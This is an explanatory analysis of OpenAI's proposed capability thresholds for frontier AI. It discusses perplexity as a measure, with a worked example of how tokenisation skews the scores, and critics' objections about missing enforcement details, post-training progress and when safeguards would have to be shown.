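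Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI wants all leading companies to share these rules so that the cautious ones do not fall behind. But it does not specify where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

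These are the parts that would make the proposal a restriction. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the proposal is an opening offer to competitors, but OpenAI has left similar gaps before. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* found that the company's earlier blueprint for federal law described preemption of state laws in far more detail than its thresholds, measurement methods or assessors.

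OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among seven tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should make this comparison, and publishes OpenAI's own scores even though they help competitors. OpenAI would use the score alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

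Altman and Brockman could use perplexity for a duty before training because developers can estimate it in advance. Perplexity is another form of the loss that OpenAI predicted for GPT-4 from much smaller runs, so a developer could estimate on 28 February whether a planned model would cross a perplexity threshold. It also reflects improvements in method that a compute threshold misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers perplexity to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

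Comparing companies would be harder, because their software may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500 units. If one company's software divides the passage into 250 tokens, its model's loss is 2.0 per token and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other's divides it into 200, the loss is 2.5 per token and the perplexity is about 12.2. Regulators could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but as Mowshowitz notes, differences in data and training methods also affect the scores.

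Mowshowitz's larger objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. GPT-5.2 scored only slightly better than GPT-4 in OpenAI's published results, despite coming out almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. A threshold set just beyond GPT-4 could have missed most of that progress. OpenAI acknowledges it used only a small amount of test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape may partly be an artefact of the measurement.

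It is also unclear when a company would have to show its safeguards. "Progress beyond" a threshold could mean training a more capable model, finishing it or letting people use it. If it means training, the example company could forecast its new model's perplexity in February, but it could test whether people can still monitor a model only on the previous one. Somebody would then have to decide how much a good result for the old model proves about the new one, and OpenAI has not proposed who should decide.
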